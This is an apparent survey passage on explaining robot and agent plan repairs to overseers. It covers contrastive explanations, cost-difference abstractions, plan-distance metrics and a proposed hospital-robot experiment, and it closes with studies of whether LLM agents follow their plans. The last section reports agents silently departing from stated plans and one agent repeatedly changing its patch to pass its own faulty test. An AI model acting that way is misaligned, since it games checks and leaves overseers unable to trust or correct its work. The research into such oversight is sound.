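This approach has three versions. In the first, the robot finds the first step where its plan departs from what the person expects, and just before that step gives enough facts to make the two plans agree through that step. It repeats this until the whole plan matches, and no later fact may make an earlier step look wrong again. In the second, the robot makes only its next action understandable, assuming that a busy person won't reconsider earlier ones. The third allows for a person having several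 equally good plans in mind and requires the robot's plan to match any one of them.

To guarantee that later facts don't undo earlier ones, the first version has to search backwards from the robot's model, which takes a lot of computation. The researchers implemented a faster forward search that backtracks when it finds a conflict. The robot therefore has to work out all the facts before it starts, though it can deliver them one at a time.

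The researchers tested the methods on people in a simulated rover task and measured workload with NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. They report that participants found the spread-out explanations less demanding than the baselines and much preferred them. Lower workload would help an overseer who is also supervising other things, but it doesn't show that participants judged the plan more accurately.

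Repairs raise a timing problem that the rover task didn't test. The overseer of repair C needs all three facts before the robot leaves for the ward, because if any one were missing, they would expect a different next step. In a longer repair, the robot could hold back any facts that explain only later steps. But an overseer who has to approve the whole repair needs those facts at the start, because by the time the robot explains a later step, it may be too late to choose another repair. The version that explains only the next action suits this overseer least, since it relies on them not looking back over the plan, which they must do to decide whether it is still the one they approved.

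## Fifth view: explain the repair by contrast with the approved plan

An overseer can compare a repair with the plan they approved. When the hospital robot drives to the ward, the overseer may ask why it isn't handing the samples to the pharmacist, as agreed. A contrastive explanation answers questions of the form "why this plan rather than that one?" Researchers call the alternative plan the foil. Model reconciliation needs an estimate of what the overseer believes, but a contrastive explanation can use the overseer's question to identify what to explain.

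### From a question to a second plan

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) treat explanation as a conversation. The user asks a contrastive question, and the system turns its foil into a constraint on the planning problem. A planner solves the constrained problem, and the user compares the new plan with the original. The user can then ask about either plan, and stops when satisfied or when further questions seem pointless.

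The researchers first studied what people ask. Fifteen people without a planning background watched animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, a delivery of packages by truck and aeroplane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They wrote 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. Six of these were about other things, such as the animation software. The other 151 fell into seven types:

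| Type of question | Number | What the hospital overseer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | 75 | Why does the robot drive to the ward? |
| Why A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Why drive to the ward now, rather than go to the nurse? |
| Why isn't A in the plan? | 17 | Why doesn't the nurse take the samples? |
| Why A before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 | Why does the hand-over come before the logging? |
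| Why this timing for A? (three types) | 14 | Why is the hand-over after one o'clock? |

Krarup and colleagues count all 151 questions as contrastive, even when the person named no alternative. For the largest group, they take the alternative to be a plan without the action. That reads a lot into the question, since someone who asks why the robot drives to the ward may only want to know the purpose of the trip. There is less need to guess with a repair, because the approved plan is an obvious alternative to compare it with.

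Suppose nurses may sign for samples and the robot has chosen the nurse repair. The overseer asks, "Why doesn't the pharmacist take the samples?" The system adds the missing action in five steps:

1. Add a new fact to the model, "pharmacist hand-over done", which is false at the start.
2. Replace the hand-over action with a copy that also makes the new fact true.
3. Add the new fact to the goal, so that every valid plan has to include the hand-over.
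4. Run the planner on the altered problem.
5. Restore the action's original name, check the new plan against the original model, and show both plans side by side with the differences highlighted.

Because the pharmacist is out and the samples must stay cold, the planner returns the fridge repair. The overseer sees that it takes nine steps instead of five and can decide whether the pharmacist's custody is worth the extra four.

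Forcing an action into a plan doesn't make the action useful. In the researchers' warehouse example, a user asks why a robot doesn't set up a certain shelf. The planner made the robot set up the shelf and then finish the job without using it. A stricter version required the action to contribute to a goal, so the robot put a pallet on the shelf and picked it up again. That plan took 29 minutes, compared with 20 for the original. Comparing a repair with a plan like this would make the repair look better than it is.

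When a user asks about one point in the plan, the system keeps the steps up to that point, swaps in the user's action and plans from the resulting state. A repair has the same structure, since the executor can't undo the steps it has already taken. In the warehouse example, one such swap left both robots carrying pallets with no shelf ready. A robot can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet, so no valid plan existed from that state, which answered the user's question.

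The constraints rarely slowed the planner much. In a test with 840 randomly generated questions, the median increase in planning time was under four seconds on every problem, although the planner found no plan in time for 86 of the questions. On harder problems, the constrained plan was often better than the original. Any plan that satisfies the constraint also solves the original problem, so a better one shows that the original wasn't optimal. An overseer's question could expose a poor repair in the same way.

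### Did people find the comparisons useful?

Twenty volunteers asked questions about the warehouse plan until they were satisfied with their understanding or no longer found the system useful. Half saw the two plans with differences and costs highlighted, and half saw them without highlighting. Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 with highlighting and 3 without. The group with highlighting also asked more questions, 5.1 on average compared with 3.7.

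Both groups could ask contrastive questions, so the study shows the value of highlighting, not of contrast. It also measured people's satisfaction, not whether they understood the plan. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for a comparison of 20 people. The test probably treated each person's several ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty.

Participants also wanted more than a list of differences. One asked for the logic behind each decision, and another wanted an argument for using one thing over another.

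### The disruption as the constraint

Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, look for what causes two plans to differ in cost. They start with a problem Π and its plan π, then add a constraint *c* that π violates. The constrained problem has a worse plan, πᶜ. If no plan satisfies the constraint, they treat the cost difference as a very large number.

They developed this for constraints that users add, but it also applies to repairs. Here Π is the problem the overseer had in mind, π is the approved plan, *c* is the pharmacist's absence and πᶜ is the repair.

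The parallel holds only for disruptions that remove options. If the goal changes or a new route opens, the repair may not be a valid plan for the original problem, and the definitions no longer apply. The researchers consider "because of the constraint" an unhelpful explanation, which makes sense when the user added the constraint. But an overseer may not know that the pharmacist is out, so the executor still has to report that first.

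### Finding the cause by removing details

An abstraction simplifies a problem by removing a detail, such as a precondition or the time an action takes. Every plan that worked before still works, and others may become possible. If the best plans with and without the constraint are then equally good, the removed detail is a cause of the original difference. In one of the researchers' examples, a delivery takes longer with truck 2 than with truck 1. Without the weight limit on a bridge, both trucks take the same time, so the cause is that truck 2 is too heavy for the bridge.

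Two measures describe an abstraction α. M is the cost of a plan, and the subscript α marks the plan found after the removal.

Conv(α) = 1 − |M(π_α) − M(πᶜ_α)| / |M(π) − M(πᶜ)|

Pert(α) = |M(π) − M(π_α)| / M(π)

The degree of convergence is the share of the cost difference that disappears. The degree of perturbation is how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan. The best abstractions explain the whole difference without changing the original plan's cost, so they have a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0.

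Suppose each step counts as 1 and only a pharmacist may accept the samples. From the robot's arrival at the pharmacy, the approved plan has three steps left and the fridge repair has seven, which leaves a difference of 4 to explain.

| Detail removed | Cost with the pharmacist in | Cost with the pharmacist out | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a pharmacist may accept samples | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
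| Samples must stay cold | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Samples must be delivered | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Logging must happen at the records office | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 |

Without the cold rule, for instance, the robot can wait at the pharmacy, which adds one step instead of four, so the convergence is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Dropping the delivery also closes the gap, but only by removing most of the task. The best explanation, from the first row, is that the repair takes four more steps because only a pharmacist may accept the samples.

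The starting point of the count matters. If the count covers the whole plan, it allows for a planner that knew about the absence in advance and waited before collecting the samples. The overseer would then be comparing the approved plan with one the robot can no longer follow.

### How people explain a difference in cost

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) tested whether people explain this way. They recruited 20 English speakers aged 18 to 57 online and gave each four planning tasks in random order. For each task, participants read a description, saw the optimal plan, and imagined adding a constraint that ruled that plan out. They then explained why the new plan was worse or why no plan was possible.

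| Task | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering meat and cereals | Why is a small unrefrigerated truck slower than a small refrigerated one? | Why is the task impossible with a large unrefrigerated truck? |
| Taking satellite images | Why does it take longer if instrument 1 takes a certain image instead of instrument 2? | Why is the task impossible with instrument 1 alone? |
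| Building two houses | Why is a train slower than a cart? | Why do big houses take longer than small ones? |
| Collecting data with a rover | Why is path 2 slower than path 1? | Why is the task impossible by path 3? |

This produced 160 explanations of 7 to 88 words. Two coders independently identified the reasons in each one, and the researchers removed the matching details from a formal model of the task to calculate convergence and perturbation. The coders also classified each explanation as causal or descriptive. For example, "More steps, because two instruments are in use" would be descriptive, but adding that instrument 1 can't take visible-light images would make it causal. The coders agreed on 89% of these classifications and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers also traced each part of the text to a likely source, such as the task description or the participant's own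 reasoning.

| Hypothesis | Result | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations correspond to abstractions | 151 of 160 explanations (94%) | Significant |
| The abstractions are fully convergent | 159 of 265 abstractions (60%) | Significant |
| Fully convergent abstractions are also non-perturbing | 127 of 159 (80%) | Significant |
| Each explanation uses a single abstraction | 71 of 151 explanations (47%) | Not significant (p = 0.26) |
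| The content comes from the task, the question, the plans or reasoning about them | 88.3% of the text | None reported |
| Explanations are causal | 123 of 160 (77%) | Significant |

The first result is weaker than it looks because the coders searched the model for a detail matching whatever reason a participant gave, so almost any relevant answer, even a descriptive one, would count as an abstraction. The tests compare each result with 50%, which the researchers chose because there was no earlier data. They describe the study as exploratory and leave confirmation to later work.

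People's explanations were also often wrong or incomplete. Of the 265 abstractions, 58 removed only part of the difference and 48 removed none of it. In the satellite task, many participants blamed the time needed to turn on and calibrate a second instrument, although these steps can overlap with other actions. An executor that imitates human explanations should check that the reasons it gives are real causes.

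Participants saw a good plan, learned that it was no longer possible, and then saw a worse one, which is the order of events in a repair. But they hadn't approved the first plan, and they wrote explanations instead of judging them, so the study can't show whether such explanations help an overseer.

### Searching for human-like explanations

Checking an abstraction means solving two planning problems, and the 2024 method tried combinations of removals without guidance. Krarup, Coles and colleagues use the study's findings to speed up the search in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*. The new search ignores the order of removals and doesn't add details to a set that already explains the difference. It also stops extending a set once the constrained plan costs no more than the original, because further removals can only increase perturbation.

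The researchers argue that perturbation must be zero as long as the constrained plan costs more than the original. The records-office row above is a counterexample: the constrained plan costs 6 and the original 3, yet perturbation is 0.33. The search would keep extending that set even though doing so could no longer lead to a non-perturbing explanation.

Three heuristics decide which set to try next. One looks for the smallest remaining cost difference, and another for the smallest change in the original plan's cost. The third looks for the smallest plan distance from the original plan, by Fox and colleagues' count. The researchers compared them with an unguided search on 42 problem instances from four standard domains:

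| Search | Seconds to first fully convergent abstraction | Seconds to first that is also non-perturbing | Fully convergent abstractions found per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 323 | 429 | 6 |
| Smallest cost difference | 232 | 339 | 8 |
| Smallest change in original cost | 252 | 356 | 8 |
| Smallest plan distance | 218 | 327 | 6 |

Plan distance was the fastest of the three heuristics, but it found fewer explanations than the other two and still took more than three and a half minutes on average to find the first one. The constraints were random, so they may not resemble real questions or disruptions.

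Krarup and colleagues report that people tend to use fewer abstractions, but 80 of the 151 explanations in the study used two or more. They also acknowledge that people may not find human-like explanations satisfactory, and plan to test this.

### Differences that cost nothing

The abstraction method explains differences in cost, but the nurse repair and the approved plan both take three steps from the pharmacy. The difference in cost is zero, so the formula for convergence divides by zero. The same is true of leaving the samples on the counter. An overseer who wanted the pharmacist to take custody would get no explanation of the change that matters most to them.

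A modeller could fix this by adding the first view's custody penalty, *k*, to the plan's cost. If *k* is less than 4, the robot still chooses the nurse, but the repair now costs 3 + *k*. Removing the penalty closes the gap, so the method can identify the loss of custody as the cause.

The side-by-side comparison doesn't depend on cost, and users can add constraints for preferences the model leaves out. An overseer who asks for the pharmacist will see the fridge repair whether or not custody has a cost. However, Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their interface highlights only differences in actions, so users have to work out for themselves how the plans differ in causal structure and how each change affects the cost. The interface gives every new action the same colour, so the overseer has to recognize that swapping the pharmacist for a nurse changes who has custody of the samples.

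## Does perceived closeness match measured divergence?

Most plan distances count changed steps, so they treat all changes as equally important, as does an interface that highlights every changed step in the same colour. A designer who uses one of these distances to choose repairs assumes that overseers will find the repair with the smallest distance closest to the plan they approved. The nearest evidence on this comes from Kulkarni and colleagues, who had people rate plans and checked how well three distances predicted the ratings.

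### Rating a self-driving car

In the first experiment, the researchers generated 40 plans for 16 driving problems, some sensible and some odd. Twenty licensed drivers watched simulations of the plans and marked each of the car's actions as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions that a driver marked as explicable. Nineteen drivers rated eight plans and one rated seven, which gave 159 ratings, about four per plan.

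The same drivers answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave, and the researchers built the mental model from the majority answers. For instance, all 20 said that a car should signal before changing lanes. Sixteen said it should keep to the centre of its lane at other times, so in the mental model the car can't speed up or slow down while moving sideways. The researchers left out two questions on which the drivers split 11 to 9. For a question about four-way stops, the table of answers and the text give different winning options, so one of them must be wrong.

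The researchers then used a planner to find the lowest-cost plans in this mental model, and assumed these were the plans people expected. They measured the action, causal-link and state-sequence distances between each rated plan and the nearest expected plan, then trained several regression models to predict the ratings from these distances.

The second experiment used the Fetch robot, which carried parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. Here an expert wrote the mental model, which gave a higher cost to carrying a drink next to a device because the drink could spill. Two people rated each plan, for a total of 40 ratings, which implies 20 plans. But the paper describes 20 plans for each of 13 problems, which would make 260.

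R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a model's predictions account for. It is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average rating.

| Model | R², car | R², delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Decision tree | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| AdaBoost (many weighted trees) | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Random forest (average of many trees) | 0.90 | 0.75 |

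### How much the 0.90 is worth

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that their model predicts with high accuracy, but its R² of 0.90 probably measures how well the forest reproduces ratings it had already learned from. They call R² a measure of fit and report the 0.90 as the value after training. They tuned the forest by trying different numbers of trees, tree depths and splitting rules, but they don't mention cross-validation, which researchers often combine with this kind of tuning to test a model on data it hasn't seen.

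That matters because a forest with deep trees could memorize the average rating of each plan and still predict badly for a new one. The 159 ratings cover only 40 plans, and everyone who rated the same plan contributes the same three distances. Setting aside some ratings at random wouldn't solve this, since other people's ratings of the same plans would remain in the training data. The researchers would have had to set aside whole plans, or better, whole driving problems. Ridge regression has only three weights and a constant to adjust, so it can't memorize 40 plans, and its much lower figures are harder to dismiss as an artefact.

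The 0.90 does indicate that drivers agreed about these plans well enough for a formula to be worth looking for. A model given only the distances has to predict the same score for everyone who rated a given plan. If the researchers trained it on individual ratings, as the count of 159 suggests, disagreement between drivers about the same plan can account for at most a tenth of the variation.

If the forest's fit is real, the gap between it and ridge regression means that ratings don't fall steadily as distance grows. There may be thresholds, or one distance may matter only when another is small. A designer couldn't assume that a repair at distance 0.2 seems half as different as one at 0.4, or even that it seems less different, because a forest can predict a higher rating for a more distant plan. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a separate model for each domain. Their method learns a predictor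 from local ratings, so a hospital would have to collect its own ratings to use it.

The choice of plans probably helped all the models, because the researchers deliberately included both explicable and inexplicable behaviour, and much of the variation may lie between those two groups. Choosing a repair often means ranking several sensible plans, which is harder than separating sensible plans from odd ones.

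### Plans the model had not seen

The follow-up tests did use new problems. The planner searched for plans with high predicted scores, and people compared these plans, action by action, with the car's or robot's lowest-cost plans.

Ten people rated the car's plans for 13 new problems and gave the explicable plan a higher score every time. The explicable plan had the lowest cost in six of these problems. It cost more in the other seven, so a planner that considered only cost would never have chosen it. Nine people rated the delivery robot's plans for eight new problems, and the explicable plans again scored higher. These plans always cost more because the robot made separate trips for drinks and devices. Plans that stacked cups on top of devices got the lowest scores.

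These results are better evidence than the R² values that the distances point in a useful direction, but they compare only the two ends of the scale. Any guide, even a short list of rules, that made the car signal first and kept cups off electronic devices would probably have won too.

### Signalling after the lane change

One of the paper's examples shows how a distance measure can go wrong. A car moves one lane to the left in three small sideways moves, called squeezes. In the explicable plan, it switches on its left signal before squeezing, while in the inexplicable plan it switches on the signal only when it is already in the new lane.

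Both plans contain the same actions, so their action distance is 0. (The paper prints only two squeezes in the explicable plan, though its rules require three, but the distance is 0 either way because repeated actions count once.) Fox and colleagues' count of dropped and added steps would also be 0 with three squeezes in each plan. Yet all 20 drivers had said the signal should come first.

Causal-link distance depends on whose model the links come from. In a model where squeezing doesn't require a signal, moving the signal to the end changes no links between the signal and the squeezes. In the drivers' model, the signal makes the squeezes possible, so moving it to the end removes those links.

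State-sequence distance does reflect the order. Suppose the model records only the car's sideways position and whether its signal is on. After one step, the car that signals first is still in its old lane with its signal on, while the other car has started to move sideways with its signal off. These two states share no facts, and neither do the states after the second and third steps. The fourth states match, so the distance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75.

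In a third plan, the car signals, changes lanes and then switches the signal off. Most drivers would find this normal. It adds one action to the expected plan, and the first four states of the two plans are identical.

| Car's plan | Action distance | State-sequence distance | State-sequence distance with 20 constant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals after changing lanes | 0 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Signals first, then switches the signal off | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

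Action distance ranks the late signal closer to the expected plan, and state-sequence distance ranks it much farther away. The last column shows that the second ranking depends on which facts the model records. If the model also records 20 facts that never change, such as the positions of parked cars, most facts match at every step and the late signal's distance drops to 0.10. This makes it the closer plan again, although the driving is the same.

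Repairs can have the same problem. Suppose the hospital robot's approved plan included checking the patient's name on the samples before handing them over. A repair that moved the check to after the hand-over would neither add nor remove actions, so RESA, which minimizes Fox and colleagues' count, would treat it as identical to the approved plan. An overseer would consider it different, because a check after the hand-over can't prevent a mix-up.

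### Distances that disagree with each other

A designer's choice of distance matters more because the distances disagree. Nguyen and colleagues show this with three short plans for the same problem. Plans 1 and 2 each have three actions and share two of them, so their action distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The action that differs takes part in two causal links in each plan, so four of the seven links differ and the causal-link distance is 4/7, or about 0.57. Plans 1 and 3, the pair from the first section, are as far apart as possible on action distance but not on state-sequence distance.

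They also measured the disagreement on six package-delivery problems. A planner had to find sets of plans that differed by at least a given amount on one distance measure, and the researchers then measured the same plans with the other two. The table gives the average results as multiples of the distance the planner had to enforce.

| Distance enforced | Action distance | State-sequence distance | Causal-link distance |
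|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 | 1.26 | 1.99 |
| State-sequence | 0.49 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Causal-link | 0.46 | 0.94 | 1 |

State-sequence and causal-link distances gave similar values, but when the planner enforced one of those two, action distance was on average about half of either. State-sequence distance also depended heavily on how much the plans differed in length. A rule such as "ask the overseer again if the repair differs by more than 0.3" would therefore have different effects depending on which distance formula it used. The planner was searching for varied plans, so the exact ratios may not hold for repairs.

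In Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, the complaint is general: earlier measures have no theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results for the same plans. Nguyen and colleagues' first and third plans are a clear case. Goldman and Kuter propose to measure how surprising one plan is to someone who already has the other. The ideal version of this can't be computed, so they approximate it with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of plan x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of the two plans joined together, the normalized compression distance is

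NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If each plan compresses to 100 bytes and the two together compress to 110, the second plan adds little that wasn't in the first, and the distance is (110 − 100)/100 = 0.1. Unlike action distance, this measure can change when the steps are reordered.

Later work applied compression distance to plan repairs. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes SHOPFIXER, a hierarchical repair program that works much like the one in the travel-planning study. The researchers ran more than 700 planning and repair problems in three domains and report that compression distance is a considerably more refined measure of stability than action distance.

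They also write that radical changes after trivial disruptions confuse users, which is plausible, but they present no data from users. They measure surprise with a compressor, so the result depends on the text of the plan and can change if the modeller renames an action. An overseer's surprise depends on what the action does, which can differ even when the text is nearly the same, as with "give samples to nurse" and "give samples to counter".

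### Which differences matter to people

Counting also treats any two different actions as equally different. *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics* (Coman and Muñoz-Avila, 2011) gives the example of a planner for ancient warfare that can attack with a battering ram, attack with a catapult or build fortifications. By Fox and colleagues' count, replacing the ram with the catapult is as big a change as replacing it with fortifications. A military expert would probably say that the first swap changes the equipment and the second changes the strategy.

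Coman and Muñoz-Avila prefer "qualitative distance", which uses knowledge of the domain. Rams and catapults are both siege engines, so the distance between a ram attack and a catapult attack can be zero. They tested the idea in Wargus, a strategy game, where they counted two plans as different only if the attacking armies had different types of unit. When they played out sets of four plans, those built with qualitative distance produced about 3.2 distinct game scores on average, compared with about 2.3 for those built with Fox and colleagues' count. The planner using the count also tended to add pointless actions, which made its plans count as more different without changing the outcome.

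This shows that a distance with domain knowledge can track real consequences better than a count, at least in one game. It doesn't show that people judge closeness that way, because the study used game scores instead of human judgement. Coman and Muñoz-Avila also point out that a domain can have several qualitative distances. A traveller might care about the ticket price but not the means of transport. Choosing a distance therefore requires knowing what the overseer cares about. For the hospital robot, a distance based on whether a member of staff has the samples would treat the nurse and the counter as different, while one based on whether the pharmacist has the samples would treat the two as the same.

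Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, try to match human intuition without such knowledge. One of their measures compares when each plan achieves each part of the goal. They illustrate it with two pairs of 15-step plans for moving crates between depots. In the first pair, the plans differ only in which truck they use. Nine of the 15 steps name the truck, so the plans share only 6 of 24 distinct actions. In the second pair, the plans contain the same actions, but one puts down a certain crate at the end instead of partway through. The table gives similarities, so 1 means identical.

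| Pair of plans | Shared actions | State sequence | Order of goals | The researchers' own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same steps, different truck | 0.25 | 0.79 | 1 | The same |
| Same actions, different order | 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 | Different |

In both cases, counting shared actions contradicts the researchers' intuition, while comparing the order of goals matches it. But they relied on their own intuition, without raters, and they say it is subjective whether plans with swapped resources are identical. Their intuition about order also varies. They describe two plans in which a satellite photographs the same two objects in opposite orders as similar "according to human intuition", although in the depot example a change of order made the plans different.

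An overseer might not share their view of the trucks either. If truck 1 is due for service, or if another team is waiting to use it, the swap is the most important change in the plan. The measure also works poorly for the hospital robot. If the goal says only that the samples are delivered and the delivery logged, then the nurse repair, the counter repair and the approved plan all achieve the first part at step 3 and the second at step 5, so they score as identical. The ward fridge repair achieves them at steps 7 and 9, so it scores lower, even though it is the only one in which the pharmacist gets the samples.

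### When the change falls

Researchers in factory scheduling have had a similar argument about how to compare an old schedule with a new one. One early measure adds up how far each operation's start time has moved. Another counts only operations that now start earlier, because an earlier start means materials and tools must be ready sooner, while a delay often takes little extra effort. Geiger (2010), in *On the comparison of plans*, argues that existing measures also miss how soon a change takes effect. Suppliers and customers need time to adjust, so a change to tomorrow's work is more disruptive than the same change to next month's work.

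His formula gives near-term changes more weight:

instability = Σ I^(min(s, s′) − t₀) · |s′ − s|

Here s and s′ are an operation's old and new starting times, t₀ is the time of the rescheduling, and I is a number between 0 and 1. If I is 1, every change counts the same and the formula reduces to the early measure. To set I, Geiger suggests asking the planner how much less a change matters if it comes a week later. If the answer is 20% less and the week has five working days, I is the fifth root of 0.8, or about 0.956. A one-day delay then counts as 1 for an operation due today and as 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 for one due in 20 working days.

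Geiger gives an argument and a formula but no data from planners. He is also concerned with the work a change causes rather than how different the new schedule seems. But timing should also matter to an overseer, because if the hospital robot changes the next step, the overseer has a few minutes to object, whereas a change to the last step can wait for an answer. None of the action, causal-link or state-sequence distances gives more weight to a change because it is imminent.

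### Making sense and staying close

The drivers in the car experiment judged whether each action made sense. They had not approved a plan beforehand, and they never saw the expected plan from which the researchers measured the distances. Their ratings therefore show how well the distances predict agreement with expectations, but not how well they predict whether a repair seems close to an approved plan. For example, an overseer who has heard about the pharmacist's absence may find the trip to the ward fridge sensible and still see it as a large departure from the plan.

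Approving a plan could make people more or less sensitive to departures from it. Someone who checked it step by step may notice small changes that a casual viewer would miss. But someone who approved it mainly for its result may remember little more than "the samples go to the pharmacist", and would judge every repair against that.

An overseer is also one person, while Kulkarni and colleagues built the drivers' mental model from majority answers. Four of the 20 drivers disagreed with that model on the question about keeping to the centre of the lane. Averages over several raters can hide such disagreement, but an overseer who belongs to the minority will find the "expected" plan odd.

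The critics of these distance measures didn't have people compare a repair with a plan they had approved. Coman and Muñoz-Avila measured game scores, Abdelwahed and colleagues relied on their own intuition, and Goldman and colleagues compared repairs by computer.

### An experiment that would test it directly

A direct test would independently vary how many steps a repair changes and whether it keeps what the overseer cared about. In most real repairs, changing few steps goes along with keeping what the overseer cared about, so a closeness rating could reflect either. The hospital robot example can provide four repairs that vary the two separately. The brief would have to allow the samples to wait, so that no repair is plainly wrong.

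| Steps dropped or added | Pharmacist receives the samples | A nurse receives the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Page the pharmacist, wait, then hand over (action distance 0.29) | Hand over to the duty nurse (0.33) |
| 4 | Store the samples in the ward fridge and return later (0.44) | Drive to the clinic, hand over to a nurse there, drive back (0.50) |

Participants would first read why they want the samples delivered. Half would learn that samples recently went missing and that they want the pharmacist to account for these personally. The other half would learn that any qualified staff member is acceptable. Both groups would then review the five-step plan, change it if they wished, and approve it. A comparison group would read the same plan without approving it, to show whether approval itself affects the ratings.

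The researchers would then tell every participant that the pharmacist is out, so that differences in what people know don't affect the results. Each participant would see a repair and answer separate questions about how similar it is to the approved plan, whether it is still the plan they approved, and whether the robot should go ahead. The researchers would also record checking times and missed faults, as in the experiment suggested under the first view.

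If people judge closeness by counting changes, similarity ratings should differ mainly between the rows of the table. If they judge it by what the repair keeps, the ratings should differ between the columns, but only for participants who wanted the pharmacist. Both groups see the same repairs, so any difference between their ratings has to come from what they meant to approve. A plan distance can't predict that difference, because it is the same for both groups.

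One scenario isn't enough, partly because its four repairs range from five steps to nine and people may dislike long plans. In other scenarios, the repair that keeps the important feature could be the shorter one. These scenarios could also include repairs that only reorder steps, and place the same change either at the next step or near the end, to test the distances' problems with order and timing.

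To avoid the weakness in the car study, researchers should fit each distance to the ratings from some scenarios and use it to predict different people's ratings in others. They should compare those predictions with a much simpler one based only on whether the repair keeps the feature named in the brief. They should also report how much participants with the same brief agree about the same repair, since that agreement limits how well any formula can predict their ratings.

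Participants might rate the duty-nurse repair as very similar to the approved plan but refuse to let the robot go ahead. A distance measure could then predict perceived closeness perfectly and still be a poor predictor of which repairs an overseer will accept.

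## Do overseers notice when an AI agent changes its plan?

All five approaches help only overseers who know that the plan has changed. Others won't ask why it changed or check whether the new steps keep what mattered to them. Five studies from 2026 bear on whether overseers notice. They concern AI agents in which a language model picks an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, reads the result, and picks the next action. If such an agent has a plan, it is usually just text that the model reads, so nothing forces the model to carry out the steps.

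### How often agents depart from a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 attempts by the coding agent SWE-agent to fix reported bugs in real software. They ran it with four language models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The agent's standing instructions contain a four-phase plan to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The agent's developers wrote this plan for bugs in general, so no overseer had approved it for the bug at hand.

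The researchers tried eight settings. Besides the standard plan and no plan at all, they removed a phase (two versions), added one (two versions), changed the order, or repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps. A program labelled each action with a phase and calculated three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Phase compliance** is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
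- **Order compliance** is the largest number of phases that the agent started in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Phase fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the attempt combined. It falls when the agent does something outside the plan.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. In one attempt, the agent found the code, patched it and submitted the patch without any tests. It covered two of the four phases, in the right order, and added nothing, so its scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the overall score is about 0.63. The measure is coarse for an overseer's purposes because any edit to the application counts as patching, so an agent that patched the wrong file could still score 1.

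Devstral-small followed the phases of the standard plan in order but added extra ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug, especially when the bug was easy. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but left out phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. On a harder set of bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average, though that comparison covers only 31 bugs.

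All four models fixed more bugs when the plan was repeated every five steps, but only DeepSeek-V3's compliance rose. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders stopped the agent from wandering off, for example into unrelated folders. Their compliance score would miss much of this change in behavior, because it counts opening an irrelevant file as finding the code.

Some departures from the plan were improvements. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the software's existing tests, which the plan didn't ask for. Liu and colleagues consider this good practice, although it lowers the fidelity score. Every model fixed fewer bugs without the plan, but each also fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. Excluding bugs whose outcome varied from run to run left 4 to 16 per model. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent with the plan had written a faulty test and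 then kept changing its patch to pass it, while the agent without the plan skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have seen these fixes in training.

### When the agent wrote the plan itself

An agent might follow its own plan more closely. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task, then gave the plan to an ordinary agent that chooses one action at a time. A rule-based program matched the agent's actions to the declared steps. The agent counted as keeping its plan if it carried out every step the program could score, in the declared order, even if it took extra actions in between.

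The tasks came from four standard tests. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Tasks | All plans kept | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Recorded web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| Tasks on working websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

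Oota and colleagues summarize the results outside WebArena as 22–45%, which leaves out one model's 12% on software bugs. Their text gives higher figures for WebArena than their table does. Even with these discrepancies, agents broke most of their plans on three of the four tests.

The test is strict because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent with a 90% chance of keeping each step, independently of the others, would keep a five-step plan 59% of the time and a nine-step plan 39% of the time. The low figures for long plans therefore don't mean that agents ignored the plans. The program also treats sensible omissions the same as careless ones. If the hospital robot skipped "drive to the pharmacy" because it was already there, the plan would count as broken.

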